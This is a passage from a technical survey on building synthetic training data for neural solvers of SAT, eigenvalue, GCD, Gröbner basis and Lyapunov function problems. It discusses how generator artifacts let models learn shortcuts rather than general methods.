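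This helps programs that search by making small changes, such as WalkSAT, which starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips a variable in a violated clause. On planted formulas, those flips tend to lead toward the planted assignment A, so WalkSAT solves these formulas much more easily than formulas of similar size that were drawn at random and kept because a solver found them satisfiable. *Quiet Planting for $k$-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) states that naively planted formulas can be solved in linear time.

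Some methods gain little from the bias in planted formulas. Unit Clause sets a random literal to true, satisfies any clause that has only one literal left, and never backtracks. It has a fair chance of success on freely drawn formulas up to a density of about 2.667, and on planted ones up to 2.679. The difference is small because Unit Clause picks its literals blindly and so hardly uses the bias. But a neural network trained on millions of planted formulas is likely to learn to use it.

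### Hiding two opposite solutions

Achlioptas and colleagues fix the generator by also rejecting clauses that the opposite of A violates. The opposite assignment flips every variable's value, so it violates exactly the clauses whose literals are all true under A. The table shows which sign patterns each generator keeps.

| Literals that agree with A | Number of patterns | Free drawing | A hidden | A and its opposite hidden |
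|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | kept | kept | rejected |
| 2 | 3 | kept | kept | kept |
| 1 | 3 | kept | kept | kept |
| 0 | 1 | kept | rejected | rejected |
| Chance that a literal agrees | | 1/2 | 4/7 | 1/2 |

The sign count now gives no information. The chance that an assignment satisfies a clause becomes 1 − α(1 − α)/2, which is the same for α as for 1 − α, so a search that starts from a random assignment has no net bias toward either hidden solution. Achlioptas and colleagues tested four leading solvers of the time, two of which search exhaustively. The new formulas were much harder for all four than ordinary planted ones and about as hard as freely drawn ones.

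The fix is imperfect for 3-SAT. Most solutions sit halfway between the two hidden ones only up to a density of 3.5. At 4.26, the expected number of solutions peaks at agreements of about 0.8 and 0.2, so solutions again cluster around both hidden assignments, though the two clusters still balance.

The repaired generator also no longer covers all satisfiable formulas, which is a bigger problem for training data. Every formula it makes has two solutions that are exact opposites. In a freely drawn formula with 100 variables and 426 clauses, the expected number of assignments that satisfy it along with their opposites is 2¹⁰⁰ × (3/4)⁴²⁶, or about 10⁻²³. The repaired generator could therefore have produced practically none of the satisfiable formulas drawn freely at this density. A model trained on its output could learn to consider only assignments that leave at least one literal false in every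 clause, which would rule out the solutions of nearly all other formulas. The generator was designed to test hand-written solvers, which couldn't adapt to this regularity as a trained model can.

Later "quiet" planting methods are meant to produce formulas that are hard to distinguish from those drawn at random without a planted solution. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* presents one such method and proposes using it to generate test problems for solvers.

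### Generating the unsatisfiable half

A model that learns to answer yes or no also needs unsatisfiable formulas, and the simplest way to supply them creates another leak. Suppose the "yes" formulas are planted and the "no" formulas are freely drawn, all at 4.26 clauses per variable or a little more. The squared difference between a variable's plain and negated occurrences, averaged over all variables, is about 12.8 in a freely drawn formula and 16.1 in a planted one. With 1,000 variables, that gap is more than five times the random variation, so a model could tell the sources apart almost perfectly without looking for a solution.

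Another approach is to build a small contradiction into each unsatisfiable formula. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) tried this as a side experiment in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. Each contradiction was one of three fixed sets of three to nine clauses, and the satisfiable formulas contained the same sets with one literal changed. NeuroUNSAT, a network trained on these formulas, reached 100% test accuracy by recognizing the contradictions. Selsam and colleagues write that, as far as they know, it was "simply memorizing a collection of specific subgraphs".

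*Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) uses both methods in a generator that needs no solver. The generator plants an assignment in each satisfiable formula and chooses the number of true literals in every clause to match a target benchmark, which gives direct control over the sign bias. It also copies the benchmark's clause lengths and variable frequencies. For an unsatisfiable formula, it picks a few variables and adds a clause for every possible pattern of signs. Three variables give eight clauses, and any assignment violates exactly one of them. The generator then adds filler clauses, drawn around a reference assignment in the same way as the satisfiable formulas.

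The gain in speed grows quickly with size. For a pair of formulas near the hardest density, the generator takes 1.8 milliseconds at 50 variables, where drawing formulas and labelling them with the solver CaDiCaL takes 2.3. At 250 variables, the times are 9.3 milliseconds and 4.1 seconds. (The October 2026 algorithm would not speed up the solver, since Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.)

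But the theorem's certificate is now easy to find. Without the eight contradictory clauses, the formula is satisfiable, because the reference assignment satisfies every other clause. A program that only checks whether some three variables occur together with all eight sign patterns would label every formula from this generator correctly, but it would miss nearly every contradiction that arises from the interaction of many clauses. Matching a benchmark's statistics doesn't fix this. Gal and colleagues use their formulas to supplement solver-labelled data, which is safer than training on the formulas alone, because the solver-labelled examples still penalize a model that looks only for the built-in contradiction.

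### NeuroSAT's pairs

For their main experiment, Selsam and colleagues used a solver despite the extra computation, and designed the data so that crude statistics would be useless. They start with an empty formula and add random clauses of varying length, a little over four literals on average. After each addition, the solver Minisat checks whether the formula is still satisfiable. When a clause makes it unsatisfiable, they keep that formula as a "no" example. They then negate one literal in the last clause, which always produces a "yes" example.

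Negating any one literal in the last clause always makes the formula satisfiable. The last clause ruled out every solution of the earlier clauses, so all its literals were false under those solutions, and the negated literal is true under all of them. With 40 variables, each formula in a pair has almost 200 clauses and about 1,000 literals, and the two formulas differ in one literal. They have the same number of clauses, clause lengths and variable frequencies, so none of these can predict the label. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) uses pairs of 3-SAT formulas with the same property to test transformers.

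The network, NeuroSAT, treats a formula as a graph with a node for each literal and each clause, and links each literal to the clauses that contain it. In each round, the clauses receive messages from their literals, and the literals then receive messages from their clauses and from their own negations. After 26 rounds, the literals vote on whether the formula is satisfiable. Renaming the variables or reordering the clauses can't affect the result, so the network can't use variable names or clause order as shortcuts. During training, the only feedback is whether the answer was right.

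NeuroSAT, trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, correctly labelled 85% of 40-variable test formulas, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Its internal values drift at low confidence for several rounds, then on many satisfiable formulas they suddenly settle into two groups, which correspond to true and false. Selsam and colleagues could read a correct solution from these groups for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, though they had never given the network a solution during training. The network had learned to search for a solution, since it could not use the formulas' statistics to predict the label.

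NeuroSAT and NeuroUNSAT have the same architecture and differ only in their training data. NeuroSAT learned to look for solutions, while NeuroUNSAT learned to look for particular contradictions, so the generator determined which method each network learned. NeuroUNSAT scored 100% on its own test set, but its method was less general than NeuroSAT's.

The pairs still have regularities. In a "yes" formula, each variable in the changed clause has the same value in every solution, because the earlier clauses had already fixed it. This generator never produces the many satisfiable formulas that have no variables fixed in this way. Pairing balances the number of "yes" and "no" formulas, but it doesn't make them more like formulas from other sources.

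### Tests on other generators

Selsam and colleagues also tested NeuroSAT on 7,200 problems about small random graphs, translated into SAT. One such problem asks whether a graph can be colored with four colors so that no two linked points match. With 512 rounds instead of 26, NeuroSAT solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable problems, although they had more than twice as many clauses as its training formulas. More rounds also helped on larger formulas from the generator used for training. At 200 variables, NeuroSAT solved under 10% of the satisfiable formulas in 26 rounds and 25% in four times as many.

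Those graph results cover only satisfiable problems. In *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, using problems from 11 sources. They trained NeuroSAT on several subsets of its original kind of data, with 10 to 40 variables. It scored 93% to 96% on new formulas of that size, 65% to 74% on formulas with 40 to 100 variables, and 54% to 59% on those with 100 to 200. Its accuracy averaged 64% to 69% across eight other kinds of problem.

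The results behind the average differ widely between sources. Fu and colleagues give separate results for GIN, another graph network trained on the same data. The ranges below cover eight training subsets. Guessing would score about 50% on balanced data.

| Test problems | Accuracy of GIN (%) |
|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | 88–94 |
| Popularity-similarity (imitates industrial formulas) | 87–95 |
| Community attachment (imitates industrial formulas) | 64–76 |
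| Vertex cover | 56–66 |
| Dominating set | 55–65 |
| Coloring | 48–60 |
| Clique | 49–57 |
| Graph automorphism | 47–54 |

The network transfers well to random 3-SAT, whose clauses come from a similar random process, but does little better than chance on cliques and automorphisms. These results differ from the 85% in the earlier study partly because the two studies measured different things. Selsam and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for many more rounds and tested whether it could find a solution, so a wrong "yes" on an unsatisfiable graph problem could not count against it. Carefully pairing the training formulas produced a method that works beyond its own generator but does not reliably distinguish satisfiable from unsatisfiable structured problems.

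Other recent tests also give mixed results. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) reports that trained graph networks solve formulas outside their training distribution when given more computation, and argues that they "do not merely learn superficial statistical patterns". One of its networks searches by gradually increasing the number of satisfied clauses. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026), graph networks did well on 3-SAT formulas with 256 variables, the largest size in training, but worse on those with 1,024. They also fell behind classical algorithms on 4-SAT. A network can therefore learn to search and still lose accuracy on larger or harder formulas.

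Fu and colleagues also found a failure that looks very much like a shortcut. As a solver such as CaDiCaL works on a formula, it derives new clauses that follow from the original ones. The researchers added these learned clauses to the training formulas, lengthening them by about 16% on average. After training on the extended formulas, NeuroSAT scored 99.9% on random 3-SAT formulas extended in the same way, but 50.0% on those without the added clauses. On the popularity-similarity formulas, it scored 99.6% with the learned clauses and 51.1% without them.

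Fu and colleagues suggest that the added clauses change the graph's structure, in particular its fractal dimension, which measures how the graph looks at different scales. A simpler explanation would be that the added clauses leak the answer. A solver that is about to prove a formula unsatisfiable usually derives very short clauses, eventually including one that requires a variable to be true and another that requires it to be false. A network could learn to check for these clauses and would have to guess when they were absent. One could test this by deleting only the shortest learned clauses from the test formulas. If accuracy fell to 50% while the fractal dimension hardly changed, the network had been relying on the leaked answer.

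## Eigenvalues and Gröbner bases: building problems from answers with random matrices

Planting a solution in a SAT formula tends to leave traces, because the solution has to satisfy every clause. In algebra, one can instead hide an answer by multiplying it by random invertible matrices. Researchers have used problems made this way to train transformers to find the eigenvalues of a matrix and to find a Gröbner basis, which is a simplified form of a system of polynomial equations.

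### Choosing the eigenvalues first

A symmetric matrix stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The multipliers 3 and 1 are the matrix's eigenvalues, and the two vectors are its eigenvectors. An n × n symmetric matrix has n eigenvalues, and standard software finds them quickly.

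Forward generation is therefore easy. Charton (2021), in *Linear algebra with transformers*, filled symmetric 5 × 5 matrices with independent random numbers from −10 to 10 and computed the eigenvalues with the NumPy library. Mathematicians call these Wigner matrices. As they grow, their eigenvalues approach the semicircle law, whose density is

p(λ) = √(4σ² − λ²) / (2πσ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the eigenvalues. For Charton's 5 × 5 matrices σ is 12.9, so nearly all the eigenvalues lie between −26 and 26. They also tend to be regularly spaced over that range, because two eigenvalues of a random matrix seldom fall close together.

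Backward generation starts from the eigenvalues. It puts them on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros elsewhere, and computes

M = QDQᵀ.

The columns of Q are eigenvectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. If D has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and the columns of Q are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2, the product is the matrix in the first example. To get a random Q, Charton draws a symmetric matrix with Gaussian coefficients and computes its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. He then replaces the eigenvalues with new ones from any chosen distribution and multiplies the matrices back together.

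This hides the answer well because the eigenvectors point in every direction with equal probability, which makes M a random pick from all the symmetric matrices with those eigenvalues. A Wigner matrix with Gaussian coefficients is also a random pick from the symmetric matrices that share its eigenvalues. Training sets made in these two ways therefore differ only in how often each set of eigenvalues occurs, so p(y) changes but q(x|y) doesn't. In the integration datasets, both changed.

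### Which training sets carry over

Charton's model predicted the eigenvalues of Wigner matrices almost perfectly, with a total error under 2%. But when the test coefficients had 1.1 times the spread of the training ones, accuracy fell to 26%, and at 1.3 times it fell to 2%. The model had not learned the basic fact that multiplying a matrix by a number multiplies its eigenvalues by the same number.

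*What is my math transformer doing?* extends the comparison to seven eigenvalue distributions. The semicircle set consists of Wigner matrices. For the uniform, Gaussian and Laplace sets, the generator draws each eigenvalue independently. (The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails.) The last three sets have only positive eigenvalues. Two use the absolute values of semicircle and Laplace eigenvalues, and the third, Marchenko–Pastur, comes from multiplying a random matrix by its own transpose. The table shows percent accuracy on 5 × 5 matrices, with a column for each training set and a row for each test set.

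| Test data | Trained on semicircle | Trained on uniform | Trained on Gaussian | Trained on Laplace | Trained on abs. semicircle | Trained on abs. Laplace | Trained on Marchenko–Pastur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Laplace | 39 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
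| Abs. semicircle | 1 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Abs. Laplace | 5 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 76 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 0 | 2 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

Models trained on matrices with Gaussian or Laplace eigenvalues work on every kind of matrix tested, while the model trained on ordinary random (Wigner) matrices works only on that kind. The Gaussian and Laplace models even learned Wigner matrices faster than the Wigner model did, reaching 99% on them after 2.4 and 2.7 million examples, compared with 3.6 million. The advantage was much larger on 8 × 8 matrices. After 36 million examples, the Laplace model scored at least 97% on all seven test sets, while the Wigner model had learned almost nothing.

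Backward generation alone does not explain this, since the uniform and positive sets also start from chosen eigenvalues and carry over less well. It does give control over which combinations of eigenvalues the model sees. Five eigenvalues drawn independently from a distribution centred on zero are all positive one time in 32, but those of a Wigner matrix almost never are, because they spread out on both sides of zero. This matches the table, where models trained on positive matrices solve 4% to 5% of the uniform, Gaussian and Laplace problems, roughly the share of those matrices that are positive, but none of the semicircle ones.

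The size of the eigenvalues also matters. The average Marchenko–Pastur eigenvalue is about 29, beyond the upper end of the semicircle distribution. Gaussian and Laplace draws have no upper limit, so they sometimes produce values that large, whereas uniform draws have a fixed bound.

Charton argues that success on positive matrices rules out interpolation between memorized examples, because only 0.4% of 8 × 8 matrices with Gaussian or Laplace eigenvalues are positive. But 0.4% of 36 million training matrices is still about 140,000, so the result is better described as learning from a less skewed distribution than as generalizing to a new kind of problem.

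The same paper offers the results as a possible counterexample to Yehuda and colleagues' argument that generators limit what a model can learn. The results don't contradict their theorem, which concerns NP-hard problems that a fast generator can never produce. Eigenvalues are easy to compute, and the Gaussian and Laplace generators can produce any symmetric matrix, apart from rounding.

Charton first suggested that models learn more from extreme cases than from typical ones, then tested the idea on matrix inversion, where the extreme cases are matrices whose largest and smallest eigenvalues differ greatly in size. This difference makes the inverse sensitive to small errors. The uniform set has the fewest such matrices, yet the model trained on it generalized about as well as the Gaussian and Laplace models. The Wigner model again generalized poorly, scoring 81% on its own matrices and at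 most 26% on the others. So extreme cases for the particular task can't be the whole explanation. The regular spacing of Wigner eigenvalues is a plausible cause in both tasks. One could test this by drawing eigenvalues independently from the semicircle distribution, which would keep their range and frequencies but remove the regular spacing.

Mixing datasets helps only if the added data supplies the missing variety. In the 2021 experiments, adding positive matrices to Wigner matrices raised accuracy on positive matrices of the same spread from 0% to 99%, but accuracy on uniform, Gaussian and Laplace sets of that spread was still only 20% to 23%. Adding matrices with Laplace eigenvalues raised accuracy to at least 96% on every test set, including positive matrices.

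### Operands and answers in the GCD experiments

With the greatest common divisor (GCD), a researcher can vary the problems and the answers separately. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) uses three rules to describe models trained on uniformly drawn numbers. A model gives the same answer to nearly every pair with the same GCD. It is correct only when the GCD is a product of primes that divide the number base. For any other GCD, it gives the largest answer it has learned to get right that divides the GCD. In base 10, a pair with a GCD of 15 gets the answer 5.

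A program that could detect only factors of 2 and 5 would find the correct GCD for 84.4% of random pairs. Charton's base-10 model scored 84.7%, but got only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100 right. Making the network larger barely helped. In base 30, a model with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

The model learned many more GCDs when small operands (the two input numbers) were as common as large ones. When the operands were drawn evenly, simple pairs such as 6 and 9 almost never appeared. Charton then drew the logarithms of the operands evenly, so that both numbers were below 100 in 11% of pairs. In base 10, the model then got 48 GCDs right instead of 13, and its accuracy rose to 97.6%. The test pairs were still drawn evenly, so here too the best training distribution differed from the test distribution.

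Charton used backward generation to change the answers. The generator draws a GCD k from 1 to 100 with probability proportional to 1/k, draws two numbers a and b with no common factor, and records the pair ka and kb with the answer k. Combined with the new operands, this raised the number of correct GCDs in base 10 from 48 to 65, and to between 87 and 91 in bases above 1,000. But accuracy on random pairs fell from 97.6% to 94.3% in base 10, and from 94.4% to 16.5% in base 2, because the training data had too few pairs with a GCD of 1 for the model to learn that answer. A smaller correction can also help, as it does with Lyapunov functions. With evenly drawn operands in base 30, making GCDs equally common in just 5% of the training pairs let the model learn 25 of them in 30 rounds of training instead of 250.

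When all the answers were made equally common, a base-10 model's accuracy on random pairs went from 81% to 6% to 4% in three successive rounds, while the number of GCDs it got right hardly changed. The model had still learned only to detect factors of 2 and 5, so it could not tell a GCD of 1 from one of 3, 7 or 9. Among random pairs with no common factor of 2 or 5, 84% have a GCD of 1, so 1 is the best guess. When every GCD from 1 to 100 is equally common, forty of them fall into this group and no guess is better than another. Over the three rounds, the model answered 1 for the whole group, then mostly 19, then 73. Its earlier answers had been right so often only because the smallest member of each group was the most common in the skewed data.

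### Gröbner bases

Take the equations x + 2y − 1 = 0 and x² − x + 2y² = 0. The first gives x = 1 − 2y, and putting this into the second gives 6y² − 2y = 0. Dividing by 6 leaves a simpler system with the same solutions:

x + 2y − 1 = 0 and y² − y/3 = 0.

The second equation now contains only y, so y must be 0 or 1/3, and the first equation then gives x. These two polynomials are a Gröbner basis of the original system.

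The general definition uses the system's ideal, which contains every polynomial one can make by multiplying the given polynomials by others and adding the results. It also requires an order for the terms, such as the dictionary-like order in which x comes before any power of y. A set of polynomials from the ideal is a Gröbner basis if the leading term of every nonzero polynomial in the ideal is divisible by the leading term of some member of the set. The original pair is not a Gröbner basis because its leading terms are x and x², but the ideal also contains y² − y/3, whose leading term is divisible by neither. Adding a few simple conditions makes the basis unique for a given order, so each problem has a single correct answer.

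Finding a Gröbner basis is NP-hard, and in the worst case the computation required grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Another drawback of forward generation is that random systems with more equations than unknowns usually have no solution, so their basis is just the number 1.

In *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023) therefore start from the basis. They use bases in shape position, like the one above. These consist of one polynomial h in the last variable and, for each other variable, an equation that sets it equal to a polynomial in the last one. To sample such a basis, the generator only has to draw polynomials in one variable and ensure that h has the highest degree. Systems with finitely many solutions, none repeated, generally have a basis of this form after a random change of coordinates.

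To turn a basis G into a problem F, the generator computes

F = U₁PU₂G.

U₁ and U₂ are triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal, zeros below it and random polynomials above it, and P changes the order of the rows. Suppose the basis is x − y and y² − 2. U₂ might add x times the second polynomial to the first, which gives xy² − x − y. P swaps the two, and U₁ might add y times the new second polynomial to the new first one. The finished problem is

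xy³ − xy − 2 = 0 and xy² − x − y = 0.

Subtraction undoes these steps without division, so the problem and the basis generate the same ideal. This generator took 7.9 seconds to produce 1,000 problems in five variables, while existing algorithms took 164 to 1,411 seconds to solve them.

### Accuracy on generated systems

Kera and colleagues trained a standard transformer on a million pairs for each setting. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test problems for which the transformer got the whole basis right. Arithmetic modulo 7 or 31 replaces every number with its remainder after division by 7 or 31.

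| Coefficients | 2 variables | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 93.7 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 86.5 |
| Modulo 7 | 72.3 | 78.1 | 71.3 | 84.3 |
| Modulo 31 | 46.8 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 28.6 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the researchers kept long problems manageable by setting more of the matrix entries to zero. The proportion of non-zero entries fell from 100% with two variables to 20% with five.

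Those zeros may also reveal parts of the answer. A row of U₂ with only zeros above the diagonal leaves its basis polynomial unchanged, and U₁ may leave it unchanged too. If each entry above the diagonal is non-zero with probability 0.2, a problem with five equations will contain, on average, more than two of the five basis polynomials unchanged. The model can copy those and only has to compute the rest. Multiplying the test problems by further random matrices would show how much the model depends on copying.

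The answers are also unusual, because the degree of h limits the number of solutions and the generator only uses degrees up to 5. Five quadratic equations in five unknowns normally have 2⁵ = 32 solutions, counting complex ones, so a model trained on this data never sees a typical system of that kind. The restriction suits some uses, such as breaking encryption schemes whose equations are designed to have a single solution.

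In a few cases, the transformer answered in under half a second while two general-purpose algorithms ran for more than 100 seconds. But a third algorithm, designed for systems with finitely many solutions, solved all the listed examples in less than 0.2 seconds.

### Systems made another way

Kera and colleagues say they aim only for in-distribution accuracy. They argue that no model will handle every system, and that users usually know what kind they need to solve. For example, cryptographers work with dense quadratic equations, while systems biologists work with sparse ones. Users would need a generator for their kind of system, and the paper leaves developing such generators to later work.

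They nevertheless ran two tests outside the training distribution. In the first, they changed the generator to draw low-degree polynomials more often. Accuracy on two-variable problems fell from 93.7% to 83.8% with fractions, from 72.3% to 52.9% modulo 7, and from 46.8% to 36.1% modulo 31. The models did worse even though the new problems look easier, with lower degrees, fewer terms, and shorter answers. The integration models had also failed on simple functions.

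The second test used the Katsura systems, a standard set of benchmarks for Gröbner basis software. The smallest is the pair x + 2y − 1 = 0 and x² − x + 2y² = 0. The Katsura bases have the same form as those in training, but the models' output was too malformed to be read as polynomials.

### What a generality theorem guarantees

Kambe, Maeda and Vaccon (2025), in *Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation*, ask how much of the space of problems this kind of generator covers. They prove that, for a fixed basis and under certain conditions, the systems a generator can produce are Zariski dense among all systems of m polynomials that generate the same ideal. Any polynomial equation in the coefficients that holds for every generated system therefore holds for every such system with that basis, so a model can't use an equation of this kind as a shortcut that works only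 on the generated data.

The theorem's conditions are restrictive. The proof assumes, without proof, that a certain set defined by polynomial equations does not split into smaller sets of the same type. The coefficients must come from a field such as the rational numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover arithmetic modulo a prime. There must also be at least twice as many equations as variables. Among the earlier experiments, only those with two variables can meet this condition. The theorem is also stated for a broader generator, which multiplies the basis by any number of elementary matrices.

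Kambe and colleagues suggest that density may explain why models do better with fractions than modulo a prime, but the evidence for this is weak. Modulo 31 with five variables, the model found the right terms in 77.9% of cases but got both the terms and the coefficients right in only 28.6%, which suggests that it has trouble with modular arithmetic. But accuracy modulo 31 was about 94% on another family of bases, built from sampled roots, so neither modular arithmetic nor a lack of density can be the whole explanation.

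Density is also a weak guarantee for training data. The whole numbers are Zariski dense among all numbers, because only the zero polynomial is zero at every whole number. For the same reason, a generator that makes polynomials only from whole-number roots produces a dense set. A model trained on its output can still learn the false rule that roots are always whole, because that rule is not a polynomial equation and density doesn't exclude it. Any actual generator also limits the degrees and coefficients, which leaves a finite number of problems, too few to be dense.

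Even complete coverage would not be enough, as SimpleLogic showed, because the frequency of each kind of problem matters too. The smallest Katsura system illustrates this. Its second polynomial equals

(x − 2y)(x + 2y − 1) + 6(y² − y/3),

so, after division by 6, the matrix construction can produce it. But the training settings favour products of much higher degree, and a model can be nearly perfect on those without learning to handle this one.

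### HATSolver

*HATSolver* (Malhou, Perret and Lauter, December 2025) extended the method from 5 variables to 13, using the matrix generator and arithmetic modulo 7. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, which takes too much computation for long systems. HATSolver first compares the tokens within each term, then the terms within each polynomial, then the polynomials, and passes the results back down. It also trains on easier problems before harder ones.

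HATSolver found the exact basis for 47% to 61% of the 13-variable test systems, depending on how many matrix entries were non-zero, and took about four to five minutes per run. With a two-hour limit, the two classical programs, STD-FGLM and Msolve, solved about a third of the sparsest systems and 5% to 7% of the densest. HATSolver clearly does better on this test set, but the problems come from its own training generator, which hides a simple answer behind long equations, as backward integration does. The classical programs are built for a much wider range of systems. They also give a correct basis whenever they finish, whereas HATSolver's output still has to be checked.

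Malhou and colleagues cite the generality theorem as support for their claim that their training data are rich and diverse, but the theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic modulo 7. Their results show how much the model depends on the generator's settings. They trained one version only on systems where 90% of the matrix entries were non-zero, without starting it on the easier problems. It solved 33.9% of new systems of that density but only 13% to 15% of those with a density of 40% or less.

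They also trained separate five-variable models on data from a second backward generator, which uses general random matrices instead of triangular ones. Those models solved 34% to 52% of their own generator's problems modulo 7. Testing models on problems from the other generator would have been straightforward, but the researchers did not do this in their main experiments, and they leave robust out-of-distribution generalization to future work.

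## Lyapunov functions: a generator designed to conceal its own steps

The generators for eigenvalues and Gröbner bases hide an answer by multiplying it by random matrices, and existing software can still solve many of the resulting problems. For Lyapunov functions, no existing solver can label most of the problems. Alfarano and colleagues therefore built a backward generator, worked out in advance how a model might recover the answer without solving the problem, and changed the construction to prevent this.

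### Stability

A dynamical system is a set of rules for how quantities change over time. With two quantities, x and y, the rules might be

ẋ = −2x + 4y and ẏ = −2x − 4y,

where a dot means a rate of change. From any starting point, the rules trace out a path, or trajectory. At the origin both rates are zero, so a system that starts there stays there. The origin is stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close. More exactly, for every distance ε there must be a distance η such that every trajectory starting within η of the origin remains within ε of it forever. The system ẋ = x fails this test, because its solutions grow exponentially from any starting point except zero.

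In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove stability without solving the equations, by finding a function V that behaves like an energy. A global Lyapunov function is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, grows without bound in every direction, and never increases along a trajectory. Let f be the right-hand sides of the equations and the gradient ∇V the list of V's partial derivatives. V changes along a trajectory at the rate ∇V · f, so the last condition is ∇V · f ≤ 0 at every point, which can be tested without knowing any trajectory.

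For the system above, V = x² + 2y² works. Its gradient is (2x, 4y), and

2x(−2x + 4y) + 4y(−2x − 4y) = −4x² − 16y²,

which is never positive. The curves on which V is constant are ellipses around the origin, and trajectories can cross them only inward. Since V also grows without bound, this holds however far away a trajectory starts. In this example V falls everywhere except at the origin, so every trajectory also converges to the origin, a property called global asymptotic stability.

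### Finding V and checking it

Mathematicians proved in the 20th century that large classes of stable systems have Lyapunov functions. But Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) point out in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* that these theorems give little help in finding one, except for simple classes such as linear systems.

In *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Korda (2026) used two AI models to prove that no algorithm can always decide, from the coefficients of a polynomial system, whether the origin is stable. The proof takes a program for which no algorithm can decide which inputs make it halt, and for each input constructs a polynomial system that is stable exactly when the program halts. Global asymptotic stability is also undecidable, so no method can take any polynomial system and either return a strictly decreasing V or correctly report that none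 exists.

A trained model only has to guess V correctly often enough to be useful, provided that someone can check the guesses. Checking means proving that V and −∇V · f are never negative. Even this is NP-hard for general polynomials of degree four, but trying to write the polynomial as a sum of squares is much easier and often works. In the example, 4x² + 16y² equals (2x)² + (4y)², so it can't be negative.

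Alfarano and colleagues use this sum-of-squares test for polynomial systems. For other systems, they search numerically for points that violate the conditions and run an SMT solver, a program that can prove inequalities by bounding functions over small regions. The SMT proof covers only a chosen ball around the origin. They tested both provers on pairs from the backward generator, whose answers are correct by construction. Within ten minutes, the sum-of-squares verifier confirmed 89.6% of these answers and the SMT solver confirmed 82.6%. Within an hour, the rates rose to 95.3% and 94.1%. All the remaining cases timed out, so neither program rejected a correct function.

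### Building a system around V

The generator starts by drawing V as a sum of two parts. The first part combines powers of the variables using a positive definite matrix, so it is positive unless every variable is zero, which guarantees that V has a single lowest point at the origin. The second part is a sum of squares of random functions that vanish at the origin, so it adds variety without making V negative. One possible result is x² + 2y² + (x − y²)².

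For non-polynomial systems, the generator may also put the first part inside an increasing function, multiply it by a positive function, or replace squares with shifted sines and cosines. The published list of positive functions includes 1 + cos(u), which is zero at u = π. A V built with this factor could therefore be zero away from the origin if its second part is not positive there, which would make the pair wrong.

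Next, the generator computes the gradient of V and draws a random function hᵢ for each variable. It multiplies each component of −∇V by hᵢ², which can't be negative, so these terms never make V increase. It sets some of the hᵢ to zero, so those variables have no such term.

It then adds vectors orthogonal to the gradient, which means that their product with ∇V is zero and they have no effect on V's rate of change. To make one, it picks two partial derivatives, swaps them, changes one sign and fills the other positions with zeros. From (2x, 4y) it gets (4y, −2x), and 2x·4y − 4y·2x is indeed zero. The generator makes between one and n such vectors for a system with n variables, and multiplies each by a random function g. Each equation of the finished system has the form

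ẋᵢ = −hᵢ² ∂V/∂xᵢ + (the i-th components of the orthogonal vectors, each times its g).

With V = x² + 2y² and all the random functions equal to 1, this gives (−2x, −4y) + (4y, −2x), the system at the start of this section. With h₁ = x + 1, h₂ = 1 and g = y, it gives

ẋ = −(x + 1)²(2x) + y(4y) and ẏ = −4y − y(2x).

The last step is to expand and simplify with SymPy:

ẋ = −2x³ − 4x² − 2x + 4y² and ẏ = −2xy − 4y.

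V now changes at the rate −4x²(x + 1)² − 16y², so it is still a Lyapunov function. The generator then repeats every step after the choice of V to produce up to five systems with the same answer. Alfarano and colleagues reason that several systems sharing a Lyapunov function should help a model learn which parts of a system determine that function.

### The shortcuts and their countermeasures

The easiest way to satisfy ∇V · f ≤ 0 is to set f = −∇V. For V = x² + 2y², this gives ẋ = −2x and ẏ = −4y, and a model can recover V by integrating −f. The task would then be integration, which transformers were already known to learn from generated data. The systems would also be unusually simple. In a negative-gradient system, the effect of y on ẋ always equals the effect of x on ẏ. In the example at the start, these effects are 4 and −2, so that system isn't the negative gradient of any function.

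The random squares prevent direct integration, but they aren't enough by themselves. Without the orthogonal vectors, each variable could only move in the direction that lowers V. The orthogonal vectors allow one variable to raise V while another lowers it by more. In the first example, at the point (1, 1), x rises at a rate of 2, which increases V, while y falls at a rate of 6, which more than offsets that increase.

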